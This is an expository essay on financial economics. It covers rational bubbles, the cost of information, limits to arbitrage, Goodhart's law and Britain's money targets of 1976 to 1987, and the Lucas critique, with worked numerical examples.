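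An anonymous comment under Smith's post disputes the day-by-day argument. If a model predicts that prices will rise until 2 p.m. on 16 October and then crash, the commenter argues, the best plan is to sell at exactly 2 p.m., so the crash will come on time. This would work for one trader if the others had not heard the forecast. It can't work for everyone, because each seller needs a buyer, and nobody who believed the forecast would buy at 1:59. Still, as the comment suggests, a doomed price can stay high if traders believe they can get out before the others.

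### Forecasting the chance of a crash

Traders could easily profit from a crash if they were certain it would come on a particular day, but not necessarily if they knew only its probability. In *Bubbles, Rational Expectations and Financial Markets* (1982), Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson worked out how prices would behave in the second case.

Suppose everyone agrees that a share has a 20% chance each year of falling by 40%, and investors require an average return of 5%. The price must then rise by 16.25% in each year without a crash, because 0.8 × 16.25 − 0.2 × 40 = 5. A trader who sells the share short gains 40% in one year out of five on average and loses 16.25% in each of the other four, an average loss of 5% a year. At best, interest on the money from the sale would make up for this loss. So nobody can make an abnormal profit from the risk of a crash, even though everybody knows about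 it.

The chance of five years in a row without a crash is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a forecaster who gave the correct 20% at the start may look foolish for years. If those five years pass without a crash, the price will have risen from 100 to 212, and a 40% fall will only take it back to 127. People who ignored the forecast will still have more than they started with, though only about as much as if they had kept their money in something safe that paid 5% a year.

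A forecast of this kind can be both public and correct. Suppose a trusted forecaster raises the probability of a crash from 20% to 40%, while the possible prices in a year's time remain 116.25 and 60. Their probability-weighted average is now 93.75, so investors who want a 5% expected return will pay only about 89 today. Trading lowers the price by 11% at once, but the chance of the crash is still 40%, as published. This assumes that the first drop does not frighten people or force them to sell, which would raise the probability further.

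Blanchard and Watson used the same reasoning to explain how a bubble might last even if everyone recognised it. The bubble is the part of the price above what expected earnings justify. If it survives each year with probability π and investors require a return r, it must grow by a factor of (1 + r)/π in each year it survives. With an 80% chance of survival and a 5% return, the factor is 1.05/0.8 = 1.3125, or growth of 31.25%. The owners know that the bubble will burst one day, but its growth compensates them for the risk.

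Other theorists doubted that such bubbles could exist among rational traders. Diba and Grossman (1985), in *The Impossibility of Rational Bubbles*, define one as a belief that confirms itself: the price depends on something irrelevant to the asset's earnings because people think it does. A share's owner can throw it away, so its price can't fall below zero, which rules out a negative bubble. If a share has no bubble today, the bubble's average value tomorrow must also be zero. Since the bubble can't be negative, its average can be zero only if it is certain to be zero, so it can never start.

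Tirole (1982) raised a different objection in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*. If every trader plans to sell an overpriced asset to another before its price falls, they cannot all succeed, because somebody must be left holding it. He argued that bubbles therefore depend on traders who do not look far enough ahead.

These objections concern bubbles, but the 20% example doesn't require a bubble. The risk could come from a war or a wave of defaults that would cut companies' earnings by 40%. So a forecaster can correctly state the chance of a crash even in a perfectly efficient market.

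### Who pays for the information

The example of the share that will fall on day 30 assumes that the forecast is free. In practice, somebody has to pay analysts to read loan contracts and company accounts. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), pointed out that this creates a contradiction. If prices already contained all the information, anyone who paid for it could do just as well by looking at the price, and would stop paying. But if nobody paid, prices would contain no information, and someone could profit by paying for it.

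In their model, the return on a risky asset has one part that traders can pay to learn and another that nobody can know. Informed traders buy when the knowable part is high, which raises the price. Uninformed traders see only the price and can't tell whether it has risen because of good news or because fewer shares happen to be on sale, so random changes in supply hide some of what informed traders know. As more traders pay for the information, the price reveals more of it and the advantage of paying shrinks. The market settles when informed traders, after paying for the information, do as well as uninformed ones.

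The model gives an exact measure of how much the price then reveals, provided that some traders pay for the information and others don't. If ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and the information, so that 1 means the price reveals everything, then

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1)/n.

Here a measures how much traders dislike risk, c is the cost of the information, and n is the variance of the knowable part of the return divided by the variance of the unknowable part. If the two parts vary equally, n is 1, and ρ² is about 0.89 when a × c is 0.05. Doubling the cost lowers ρ² to about 0.78. The formula does not include the randomness of supply because its two effects on ρ² cancel exactly. More randomness hides more of the information, but it also makes the information more profitable, so more traders buy it.

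Grossman and Stiglitz wrote that they wanted to "redefine the Efficient Markets notion, not destroy it", and their result is compatible with prices that are nearly right. If warning signs of a crash are cheap to find, prices should already reflect most of them. Prices should be further off where information is expensive, for example where someone would have to read thousands of mortgage files to get it.

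Their objection also concerns the supply of forecasts more than the response to them. Once a forecast is free and public, nothing in the model stops traders from moving the price immediately. But a private firm has little reason to pay for a good crash forecast and then give it away. It would do better to trade first and publish afterwards, if at all. A central bank or a university can publish first because it does not depend on trading profits.

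### Why traders may leave a wrong price alone

Traders who know that a price is too high must still bet against it to correct it, and the bet can lose a great deal of money before it pays off. A trader who sells short at 100 and sees the price rise to 150 has lost 50 so far, and the broker will probably demand more cash as security. Economists call the obstacles to such trades limits to arbitrage.

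One obstacle is the mood of other investors, which Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann studied in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990). Noise traders are people who trade on mistaken beliefs, and in the model those beliefs change unpredictably. Better-informed traders have short horizons, so they must soon sell at whatever price the noise traders' mood then supports. This makes an asset risky even if its earnings are certain. In the model, two assets pay the same safe dividend but sell at different prices.

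Suppose a share is worth 60 and sells at 100. There is a 70% chance that the enthusiasm will pass within a year, taking the price to 60, and a 30% chance that it will grow and take the price to 160. A trader who sells short and must close the position after a year gains 10 on average, but has a 30% chance of losing 60. A cautious trader will make only a small bet, and small bets may not bring the price down. A trader with a longer horizon could wait, so this obstacle matters most to traders who must close their positions sooner.

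*The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, gives one reason why professional traders often can't wait for a mispricing to correct. Most of them invest other people's money, and their clients judge them by recent results. If the mispricing grows, a fund that has bet against it loses money, its clients withdraw, and it must close its positions just when the opportunity is best.

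Suppose a fund has $100 million, and its managers think a share trading at $100 is worth $60. They sell a million shares short and keep the value of the short position equal to the fund's capital. The price rises to $130, so the fund loses $30 million, and its clients withdraw half of the remaining $70 million. With $35 million left, the fund can stay short of only about 269,000 shares, so it must buy back the other 731,000, even though its managers still think the share is worth $60. This buying pushes the price up further. Even if the managers are right and the price then falls from $130 to $60, the fund earns only about $19 million on its reduced position, and the clients end up with about $89 million of their original $100 million.

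The Reserve Bank of Australia's survey, *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2000), explains that if prices drift away from their proper level and return gradually, the profit in any one month is small and uncertain. A share that is 40 points too high at 100 and takes five years to correct falls by an average of two thirds of a point a month, while ordinary monthly movements are often several times as large. Fund managers and statisticians may both miss the correction. Such a price can also react quickly to news and look almost like a random walk, so quick reactions to news are weak evidence that the price is at the right level.

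Even traders with plenty of money may hesitate because they depend on one another's timing. In the model in Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier's *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003), traders learn one after another that a price is too high, but nobody knows how many others have already learned it, and no trader is large enough to bring the price down alone.

In a simple example, ten funds learn that a price is too high, one each week for ten weeks, and the price will collapse once six have sold. A fund that has just found out may be the first, and able to profit from weeks of further growth, or the last, and better off selling today. It will often make sense to wait a while before selling. By the tenth week every fund knows that the price is too high, but no fund knows that all the others know, and the price may still be rising.

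In this model, a public event that carries little new information about value can still cause a crash, because it lets traders act at the same time. A dated warning from a trusted forecaster would be such an event. The model therefore explains how a bubble can outlast widespread private doubt, and why it might collapse on the day someone voices that doubt in public. The model supports the efficient-markets argument when the forecast is public and believed, but undermines it when the knowledge is private and scattered.

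### Replies from defenders of efficient markets

One reply is that critics have attacked a claim that is not part of the hypothesis. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, efficient markets, and the Nobel Prize* attributes much of the confusion to ignorance of Fama's definition, which concerns only whether prices contain the available information. On this view, competition will produce efficient prices wherever traders can enter the market fairly freely and information is cheap.

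In *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Its Critics*, Malkiel (2003) calls a market efficient if investors can't get above-average returns without taking above-average risks. He illustrates this with an old joke in which a student stoops to pick up a $100 bill and a finance professor says not to bother, because if it were real it wouldn't be there. Malkiel accepts that markets make serious mistakes and that internet shares were in a bubble in 1999 and early 2000, but he denies that anyone could reliably have profited from such mistakes in advance. He adds that profitable patterns tend to vanish once people write about them. For example, the "January effect", a rise in share prices in early January, seems to have faded soon after researchers discovered it.

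Malkiel's definition makes the hypothesis easier to defend, but it weakens the argument about crashes. That argument depends on traders who can profit from a correct forecast, because their selling brings the crash forward. If a share sells for 100 when it is worth 60, and nobody can safely profit from the difference, nothing forces the price down when a forecaster points this out. An efficient market in Malkiel's sense can therefore contain a bubble that some people have correctly identified.

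The January effect also differs from a crash because traders could bet on it every year, in small amounts and on a known date. They therefore had many chances to compete it away, whereas a forecast of a crash may offer one chance in a career.

Sumner (2010), in *The EMH; reply to my critics*, accepts that some people who foresaw the 2008 crisis had probably seen something the market missed. But he objects that nobody can tell them apart from those who were lucky, so their forecasts are of little practical use to investors or officials. If 1,000 commentators each pick a year at random from the next ten and predict a crash in it, about 100 will be right about a single crash by luck. If there is one crash in each of two successive decades and they guess again for the second, about ten will be right both times and will probably become famous.

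This is a serious problem for anyone who judges forecasters only by their record. But the post also quotes a good answer from the blogger Adam Ozimek. He cites a writer known as Calculated Risk, who identified the American housing bubble through detailed knowledge of the housing business, from estate agents to the firms that packaged mortgages for investors. Ozimek sees no reason to demand that such an expert also predict the next bubble in gold or oil. He adds that Sumner's test could not distinguish a world where one bubble in five is identifiable from a world where none is. Officials can consider the reasons for a forecast as well as the forecaster's record. For IndyMac, the insurer's estimate of how much new capital the bank needed was useful evidence in itself.

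Sumner does not think the hypothesis is literally true. He says it does not easily explain the crash of 1987, when American share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day. He hopes that pundits and investors will keep looking for bubbles in the belief that markets are inefficient, because their efforts help to make markets efficient. This is the contradiction that Grossman and Stiglitz found, and it leaves room for some crash forecasts to be better than the market's.

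### Forecasts that nobody can profit from

The efficient-markets argument is about trading profits, but people also want warnings of a crisis for other reasons. Lucas himself noted that an "efficient" price need not be a socially desirable one. The economist Stephen Williamson had argued that financial crises are inherently unpredictable, since people who could predict one would profit in advance. Smith replied by comparing a crisis to an asteroid on course to hit the Earth. Share prices will fall as soon as astronomers confirm the date of impact, so nobody can then profit from the forecast, but people still have time to move away and store food. If engineers can deflect the asteroid, the forecast is even more useful, although the impact never happens.

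A commenter objected that an asteroid affects prices from outside, whereas a financial crisis consists of falling prices. If traders could predict the fall, it would happen at once, and the prediction would be part of the crisis. Smith accepted much of this for a crisis that is simply a rapid fall in prices. But a crisis can also be a wave of defaults, which traders can't bring forward by selling shares. As the defaults became more likely, prices would fall and companies, households and governments would prepare. The defaults would then do less damage. Smith thought it even more likely that people would prevent a crisis if they could see it coming far enough ahead.

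Most of the harm in a financial crisis comes from bank failures, bankruptcies and lost jobs, which usually take longer than a fall in share prices. A warning may leave no time to sell before prices fall but still leave months to raise capital or reduce debts.

Bringing the fall forward can itself reduce losses. Suppose a bank lends $80,000 against each house that sells for $100,000, and makes 1,000 such loans a month. If house prices then fall by 40%, each house is worth $60,000, and the bank loses $20,000 on every borrower who defaults. If a warning brings the fall forward by a year, the bank never makes 12,000 of these loans and avoids up to $240 million in losses. A week's notice, as in Lucas's example, would save it only about $5 million.

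An early fall can also do harm by taking away time that weak banks might have used to find new money, as IndyMac's supervisor complained. A regulator who receives the forecast privately is more likely to preserve that time, since prices have not yet moved. But if the regulator suddenly orders several banks to raise capital, traders may guess the reason and start to sell.

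## From 1975: Goodhart's law and the British money targets

Inflation was high in many countries in the early 1970s, and many central banks tried to control it by controlling the amount of money in the economy. No single figure measures this amount, because current accounts, savings accounts and other things that people can quickly turn into cash can also be counted as money. Each central bank therefore compared several totals, known as monetary aggregates, and tended to pick the one with the steadiest past link to national income.

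By 1975 many of these links had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that the worst breakdowns were usually in the aggregates that central banks had chosen. His remark about this became Goodhart's law.

### The equation that failed

Goodhart had helped find one of the links himself. In 1970 he and his colleague Andrew Crockett studied how the amount of money people in Britain held varied with income and interest rates. They looked at M1, roughly cash plus current accounts, and at a broader aggregate, sterling M3 (£M3), which adds other sterling deposits at British banks. The equations for both looked stable.

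The Bank used this result to argue against the direct limits on bank credit that had applied, with few breaks, since 1939. If people reliably held less money when interest rates rose, the Bank could restrain money growth with interest rates alone. The limits ended in 1971, and in 1972 and 1973 £M3 grew far faster than the equation implied. Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that "his" equation had failed within a couple of years.

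He thought the reform had changed how banks behaved. They now competed for large deposits by offering high interest rates, sometimes so high that a company could arguably profit by borrowing from a bank and redepositing the money. This raised £M3 although nobody was spending more on goods. The equation for M1, which contained few such deposits, still held. The Bank had used a past pattern to justify the reform, which then changed the conditions behind that pattern. This happened before Britain had published any money target.

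### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Goodhart made his remark in a paper for a conference in Sydney, *Problems of monetary management* (1975). He has since quoted it in two forms. In one, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when an authority puts pressure on it for control purposes. The other omits "tend to", so it allows no exceptions. In a later account, *Goodhart's law*, he called the remark a humorous throwaway line that rested on "some limited empirical observation". He contrasted it with the Lucas critique, which makes a similar point through formal analysis.

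The regularity can be genuine. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales in April may predict the number of weddings in June and perhaps of births a year or so later. But if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying.

The most familiar wording of Goodhart's law comes from the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about the auditing of universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is about the measure itself, and it fits cases such as exam results, which, as Radix UK's *Big data* points out, tend to improve because teachers teach to the test. Goodhart's original sentence is about a link between two quantities, so £M3 could stop predicting national income even if it remained an accurate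 count of bank deposits.

Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell put forward in the 1970s, unlike Goodhart's, also predicts damage to the activity being measured. Campbell argued that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. A school that drills its pupils for a mathematics test may produce misleading scores, as Goodhart's law predicts, and may also teach less history.

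### How banks and depositors break the link

The velocity of money is national income divided by the amount of money, or V = Y/M. If income is £300 billion a year and £M3 is £100 billion, velocity is 3. For small changes, the growth of income is roughly the growth of money plus the growth of velocity. So if velocity rises by 1% a year and a government wants income to grow by 10%, it should let money grow by 9%. This works even if velocity changes, as long as the changes are predictable.

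Suppose the authorities make it costly for banks to take in more deposits. A company with £10 million to spare would normally put it in a bank, which would lend it to a second company. Instead, the second company can issue a bill, a promise to repay in, say, three months, and the bank can guarantee it for a fee. The first company buys the bill. It then owns something almost as safe and convenient as a deposit, and the second company has the £10 million, but the statistics show no new deposit.

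If £10 billion moves out of deposits in this way, £M3 falls from £100 billion to £90 billion. Spending is still £300 billion, so velocity rises from 3 to 3.33. An official who relies on the old velocity will wrongly expect income to fall to £270 billion. When the control ends and the money returns to the banks, £M3 rises by 11%, and the same official will make the opposite mistake and expect a boom.

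Britain had a control of this kind, which officials nicknamed the "corset". Late in 1973 the government ordered the Bank to slow the growth of money without raising interest rates. Goodhart set out the options, and the Bank chose to penalise banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. He thought the corset worked rather well at first, because the growth of £M3 slowed sharply. Batini and Nelson (2005), in *The U.K.'s Rocky Road to Stability*, doubt that it restrained spending even then. The corset was designed to hold back certificates of deposit, large tradable deposits that hardly anyone uses to pay for things.

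When the authorities reimposed the corset later in the decade, banks were better prepared to get round it with bills. After the government abolished exchange controls in October 1979, banks could also avoid the corset by moving business abroad, so the government removed it in the summer of 1980. The Bank's staff expected returning deposits to help raise £M3 by a little over 2% in a month. It rose by nearly 5%, about half of what the target allowed for a whole year. According to Goodhart, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher was unsure whether the Bank's officials were "fools or knaves".

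### The targets of 1976 to 1987

The Labour Chancellor, Denis Healey, announced the first target in July 1976, during a crisis of confidence in the pound. Broad money was to grow by about 12% over the year. The Conservatives, who won the 1979 election, put £M3 at the centre of their economic plan. In 1980 they set a target range of 7% to 11% for its growth, to fall by one point a year to between 4% and 8% in 1983–84.

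£M3 was soon growing by about 20% a year. Under the old relationship, this signalled high inflation to come and implied that interest rates should rise. But the economy was in a steep recession, the pound had risen sharply, and annual inflation fell from 22% in May 1980 to 13% the following January. Hotson (2010), a former junior economist at the Bank, writes in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* that he heard the Governor, Gordon Richardson, had compared £M3 to a garden thermometer. If it shows warm weather when you can see frost on the ground, you conclude that it is broken. Between July 1980 and March 1981 the authorities cut interest rates from 17% to 12%, although £M3 was above its target range.

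They could not be sure that this was safe. The £M3 equation had also broken down in 1972–73, and that time inflation surged afterwards. In *Setting monetary objectives*, Fforde (1982), a senior official at the Bank, attributed much of that surge to higher energy prices and wages linked to prices. Goodhart recalls that for several years in the early 1980s officials waited anxiously for the extra money to feed through into spending. It didn't, but they could not have known that in advance from the equation's failure.

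From 1982 the government also set a range for two other aggregates. It suspended the £M3 target in October 1985, set one last range of 11% to 15%, which £M3 overshot, and set no target for broad money in the Budget of March 1987. In the Bank of England's *Financial change and broad money*, a lecture of October 1986, Richardson's successor, Robin Leigh-Pemberton, acknowledged that only two of the last six annual targets for £M3 had been met. He said the velocity of broad money had risen fairly steadily from the end of the Second World War until 1979, except in 1971–73, but had fallen by an average of 4% a year since 1980.

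Batini and Nelson report that in 1980 the Treasury expected the velocity of £M3 to keep rising by about 1.25% a year. On that assumption, money growth of 9% would mean income growth of about 10%. If velocity falls by 4% instead, the same money growth allows income to grow by only about 5%. Meeting the targets might therefore have squeezed the economy much harder than ministers intended. The government missed most of its targets but largely achieved their purpose, since inflation had come down to about 3% by the time of the lecture, helped by cheap imported commodities.

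### When the authority changes the measure

The authority that sets a target can spoil it, just as depositors and banks can. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart adds that the authority wants to show it has met the target, so it may change its own behaviour to improve the figure or ignore manipulation of the figure by the firms it regulates.

A British practice called overfunding is an example of the first of these. The government sold more bonds to the public than it needed to cover its deficit. Buyers paid from their bank accounts, which reduced deposits and therefore £M3. The authorities then used the money to repay government debt held by the banks and, later, to take over short-term company debts from them. Companies could still get credit, but less of it showed up in £M3.

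Fforde had a respectable reason for overfunding. High and unstable inflation had driven companies to borrow from banks instead of issuing long-term bonds, which had swollen bank deposits, and overfunding offset this distortion. But he conceded that it raised awkward questions about the government's role in company finance. Hotson mentions a further complaint, that company treasurers could issue bills cheaply and deposit the proceeds at a profit, which would push £M3 up again.

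The government also changed the target itself. The 1980 plan set a range of 5% to 9% for 1982–83, but the 1982 Budget raised it to 8% to 12%. £M3 stayed within the new range, which accounts for one of the two successes in Leigh-Pemberton's count. After an overshoot, ministers could also measure the next year's growth from the higher level £M3 had reached, so the earlier excess no longer counted. They did all this in public, and anyone who followed the figures closely could have seen it. But the number of targets met is a poor measure of how well the government controlled money.

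### How much of the breakdown targeting caused

The pattern Goodhart originally observed may be partly due to chance. If a central bank compares five aggregates and picks the one with the steadiest record, part of that steadiness is probably luck that won't continue. The chosen aggregate would then tend to lose more of its steadiness than the others, even if nobody reacted to the choice. Computer scientists later listed this effect as one of four variants of Goodhart's law.

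Leigh-Pemberton blamed changes in finance. With exchange controls and the corset gone, banks moved into mortgage lending and competed with building societies, the mutual lenders that had dominated it. Household debt rose from about 40% of annual income to almost 70%. Banks also paid more for deposits. In 1980, 71% of deposits at the big London banks were in accounts that paid no interest or needed only seven days' notice; by 1985, 41% were. Interest rates were now well above inflation, which also made bank deposits more attractive.

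The lecture's breakdown by type of depositor supports him. Households' bank deposits had grown no faster than their incomes. The whole fall in the velocity of £M3 came from companies and financial institutions, including building societies. A building society keeps deposits in proportion to its size, so when mortgage lending booms, £M3 can grow much faster than national income.

None of this required a money target, though the corset in effect did, since its purpose was to hold down the growth of broad money. A fall in velocity of 4% a year for six years comes to about 22%. As a rough estimate, deposits that returned after the corset could explain about a fifth of that fall if they raised £M3 by 5%, and about two fifths if they raised it by 10%. Their return would also have lowered velocity only early on, whereas the velocity of £M3 fell faster as the decade went on.

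M4, which includes building society deposits, provides another check because the government never targeted it in these years. By 1986, according to Batini and Nelson, its velocity was at least 10% below its earlier trend, compared with 15% or more for £M3. Most of the break was therefore probably common to both, though the comparison is weakened because M4 contains most of the same bank deposits.

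M1 is a better test. Its equation still looked reasonably stable in 1978, but a Bank economist who updated it in 1982 told Hotson that he had found it "useless for policy". Banks had begun to pay interest on current accounts. M1 became a target only in 1982, so targeting was probably not the cause. Fforde wrote that many of his colleagues had undergone "road-to-Damascus conversions" to M1 but soon lost faith in it.

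The opposite happened with M0, which consists mostly of notes and coins. The government targeted it from 1984, yet Batini and Nelson place the break in its trend later, after Britain began to target inflation directly in 1992. But the authorities did not penalise anyone for holding cash. They relied on short-term interest rates and monitored M0. The corset, by contrast, gave banks a direct reason to move business out of £M3. Ordinary depositors gained nothing by helping or hindering a published target, and there is little sign that publication by itself changed their behaviour.

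The economist David Cobham disagrees that the relationship became less reliable, pointing out that the growth rate of broad money's velocity varied no more in the 1980s than before. Batini and Nelson reply that officials had made an assumption about the level of velocity. If velocity falls by exactly 4% every year, its growth rate does not vary at all, but anyone who expects it to rise by 1.25% a year will overestimate its level by more each year.

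Hotson makes the more basic objection that the targets were never based on a stable equation, so targeting could not have destroyed one. In 1977 two of the Bank's economists reported that they had looked for a simple equation for M3 and could not find one. Officials worked instead from an accounting identity. Apart from some smaller items, the growth of £M3 equals government borrowing, minus government bonds sold to the public outside the banks, plus bank lending to the private sector, plus money from abroad. A limit on £M3 was therefore a way to put pressure on government borrowing and make the Treasury raise interest rates sooner. *The long road to 1981*, a history based on official papers, likewise finds that from 1975 the authorities took money targets seriously to placate financial markets.

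Hotson is convincing about the Labour targets, but less so about the 1980 plan. The Treasury published an assumption about velocity that year, and Fforde says that new research, which allowed for the upheaval of 1971, had encouraged ministers to think that controlling £M3 would reliably bring inflation down. Goodhart and others at the Bank warned them that the link was too weak to rely on so heavily. Ministers published precise targets with no caveats because they wanted the policy to look firm.

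Other countries' experience also suggests that targeting was not enough to break the link between money and income. Canada and Australia gave up money targets, and the United States had to redefine its own. "We did not leave the monetary aggregates; they left us," a governor of the Bank of Canada is supposed to have said, though Goodhart has credited the line to two different governors. Germany and Switzerland had targeted money since the mid-1970s with more success. Leigh-Pemberton said the relationship between money and income in Germany had stayed "enviably predictable", though it might be starting to shift. He suggested that German and Swiss banks had long offered every kind of financial service, and so had avoided some of the competition that broke out in Britain when the barriers between banks and building societies were removed.

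## From 1976: the Lucas critique of policy models

In his 1975 remark, Goodhart did not explain which relationships would break down, or by how much. Lucas gave a more general argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), where he criticised the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. Such a model consists of equations for household spending, company investment, wages and so on, which economists fit to past data. To judge a proposed tax cut, they put it into the equations and calculate its predicted effects.

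Lucas summed up his case as a syllogism. The equations in an econometric model describe the decisions of people and firms. Their best decisions depend on what they expect, including what they expect the government to do. Therefore "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models", so equations that fit the data under one policy may predict poorly under another.

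According to Sergi's *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch had already made a similar complaint in 1938 about an early model by Jan Tinbergen. Lucas's contribution was to trace the instability to individual decisions, which gave economists a way to work out how the equations would change.

### Numbers that depend on the policy rule

The models that Lucas criticised had the form

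y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

Here y is the state of the economy, x is the policy, and ε stands for random shocks. θ is a list of numbers, such as the share of an extra dollar that households spend, that economists estimated from past data. To compare two policies, they changed x and kept θ fixed.

Lucas proposed two equations instead:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t)).

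The first equation is the policy rule. If a central bank raises interest rates whenever inflation passes 3%, that 3% is one of the numbers in λ, while η covers the bank's unpredictable departures from its rule. The second equation is the old one, except that θ now depends on λ because people adapt to the rule. A new rule therefore affects the economy directly, through x, and indirectly, through θ. The old models left out the indirect effect. A number in θ is a structural parameter if it stays the same whatever λ is.

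To calculate θ(λ), economists need an assumption about how people form expectations. Lucas used rational expectations, an idea from the economist John Muth. People with rational expectations can be wrong in any given year, but they are right on average, because they use the true probabilities given what they know. If a new policy raises average inflation from 2% to 6%, the inflation they expect also rises from 2% to 6% once they understand the policy. This expectation is a fixed point, like those in the 1954 papers on public forecasts, because people act on it and the outcome matches it on average.

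Lucas argued that an outsider can predict how people will respond to a new policy only if they and the outsider agree on what the policy is. He did not make the stronger claim that people could guess a new policy instantly.

### Inflation and the brickmakers

Lucas's best-known example concerns the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists in the 1960s thought governments could use this pattern to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Lucas's version uses output instead of unemployment.

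Suppose each brickmaker sees only the price of bricks in her own town. When that price rises, she gains by making more bricks now if the cause is strong local demand, but not if all prices are rising, because the extra money then buys no more than before. She can't tell which has happened, so she attributes part of any unexpected price change to each cause.

How she divides it depends on experience. Let σ² be the variance of the general price level around what people expected, and τ² the variance of local prices around the general level. Her best estimate attributes a share w = τ²/(σ² + τ²) of the surprise to local demand. If she makes β% more bricks for each 1% by which she thinks her own price has risen relative to others, then her output rises by wβ% for each 1% of surprise. Across all the towns the local differences cancel out, which leaves

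output relative to normal = wβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose w is one half, β is 1, and everyone expects inflation of 2%. In a year when inflation turns out to be 6%, each brickmaker typically sees her price rise four points more than she expected, attributes two of those points to local demand, and makes 2% more bricks. Most brickmakers have mistaken some of the general inflation for local demand, but total output still rises to 2% above normal. In a year of 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal, and in a year of no inflation it is 1% below. An economist who plots output against inflation for these years finds a straight line, with output half a percent higher for each extra point of inflation.

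A government that trusts the line might aim for 6% inflation every year, in the hope of keeping output 2% above normal. This works in the first year. But once the brickmakers expect 6%, it no longer surprises them, and output returns to normal. The country now has four more points of inflation and no extra output. To get the 2% back, the government would have to surprise people again with 10% inflation.

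The economist's line was output = 0.5 × inflation − 1, and under the new policy it becomes output = 0.5 × inflation − 3. The slope also changes if the new policy makes inflation erratic. If σ² is nine times τ², w falls to one tenth, and a four-point surprise raises output by only 0.4%. Both the slope and the constant therefore depend on the policy rule. Only β is a structural parameter, because Lucas took it to reflect technology and tastes, such as how easily producers can store goods and how willing people are to work more this year and less the next.

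Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued that the trade-off was not permanent, so lasting inflation would not change average unemployment. Economists had tested this claim in simulations, and most of the major models contradicted it. Lucas showed that these tests would contradict Friedman and Phelps even if they were right. Suppose half of any unusual inflation carries over into the next year, and the brickmakers know it. The best-fitting equation then has a coefficient of 0.5 on this year's inflation and −0.25 on last year's. These sum to 0.25, so a simulation implies that each point of permanent inflation raises output by a quarter of a percent for ever. The true long-run effect is zero, because the brickmakers would come to expect the higher average.

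The 1970s seemed to support Lucas. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) describes how he and Thomas Sargent cited the decade in 1979 as evidence against the Keynesian models. In the late 1960s those models had implied that the United States could keep unemployment at 4% if it accepted 4% inflation. Inflation then reached 12% in December 1974, and unemployment 9% a month later. Lucas and Sargent called this "econometric failure on a grand scale". Keynesian economists looked for other explanations, and the price of oil had risen steeply, which can raise both inflation and unemployment. The decade shows that the old trade-off was unreliable, but not how much of the failure came from changed expectations.

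### A temporary tax credit

Lucas also examined the investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price firms pay for new equipment. In 1967 the economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effects with a method that treated every tax change as permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight recessions wants firms to see it as temporary, so they buy equipment now instead of later.

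Lucas assumed that capital costs firms 14% a year and that equipment loses 15% of its value each year. A firm that buys a machine for $100 and sells it a year later therefore pays $114 including interest and gets $85 back, so the year's use costs $29. A permanent 10% credit cuts the price of a new machine to $90. It also cuts the resale value to $76.50, because buyers can get new machines for less too. The year's use then costs $26.10, a saving of only $2.90.

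If the credit is available for this year only, the firm still pays $90, but it can sell the machine for $85 once new ones cost $100 again. Using it for the year costs $17.60. The credit also affects firms in years when it is not available. If they expect it next year, they would rather wait, because a machine bought today will lose value when the credit takes effect.

| What firms expect | Cost of a year's use without the credit | Cost with the credit | Difference |
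|---|---|---|---|
| No credit at first, then a permanent one | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| Credit for one year, then none for five years on average | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |
| Credit every other year | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

In Lucas's model the extra investment is proportional to the difference in the last column. Switching on a credit that comes every other year therefore has about seven times the effect that Hall and Jorgenson's method would give. In the more realistic case, where the credit is off for five years on average, the effect is about 4.5 times what their method would give. Lucas thought this figure would be somewhat smaller if the model allowed for firms that take longer than a year to adjust.

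Part of the surge is investment that firms had put off while they waited for the credit. The figures therefore compare good and bad years under one rule and don't measure the gain from adopting the rule. Lucas also couldn't say what the actual credit of 1962 had achieved, because it was new and nobody knew what rule firms thought the government was following.

### Good forecasts from a misleading model

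A model can forecast well and still be useless for choosing a policy. In the first year that the brickmakers fully expect 6% inflation, the old equation predicts output 2% above normal, but output is normal. The forecaster can make next year's forecast right by subtracting two from the equation's constant. But the slope is still one half, so if the government uses the corrected equation to see what 10% inflation would do, it will again predict a lasting gain of 2%.

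Lucas pointed out that professional forecasters routinely made corrections of this kind. They re-estimated their equations, adjusted the constants to match recent errors, and rarely used data from before 1947, although annual figures went back to 1929. If θ had been fixed, the older data would have made their estimates more precise. Lucas did not blame the forecasters, since the corrections improved their forecasts, but he objected to using that success as evidence that the same models could compare long-term policies. When a model's parameters drift, the error can be small a few months ahead and grow without limit over longer periods.

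Some policy changes make even short-term forecasts wrong. A household that spends 90% of what it regards as its lasting income will cut its spending by $900 a year if its income falls permanently by $1,000 a year. If it instead loses $1,000 once, through a tax surcharge that everyone knows is temporary, its lasting income falls by only about $50 a year at an interest rate of 5%, so it cuts its spending by about $45 a year. A model fitted to a mixture of lasting and temporary changes in income will predict a cut between these two amounts, and will be wrong as soon as the surcharge begins.

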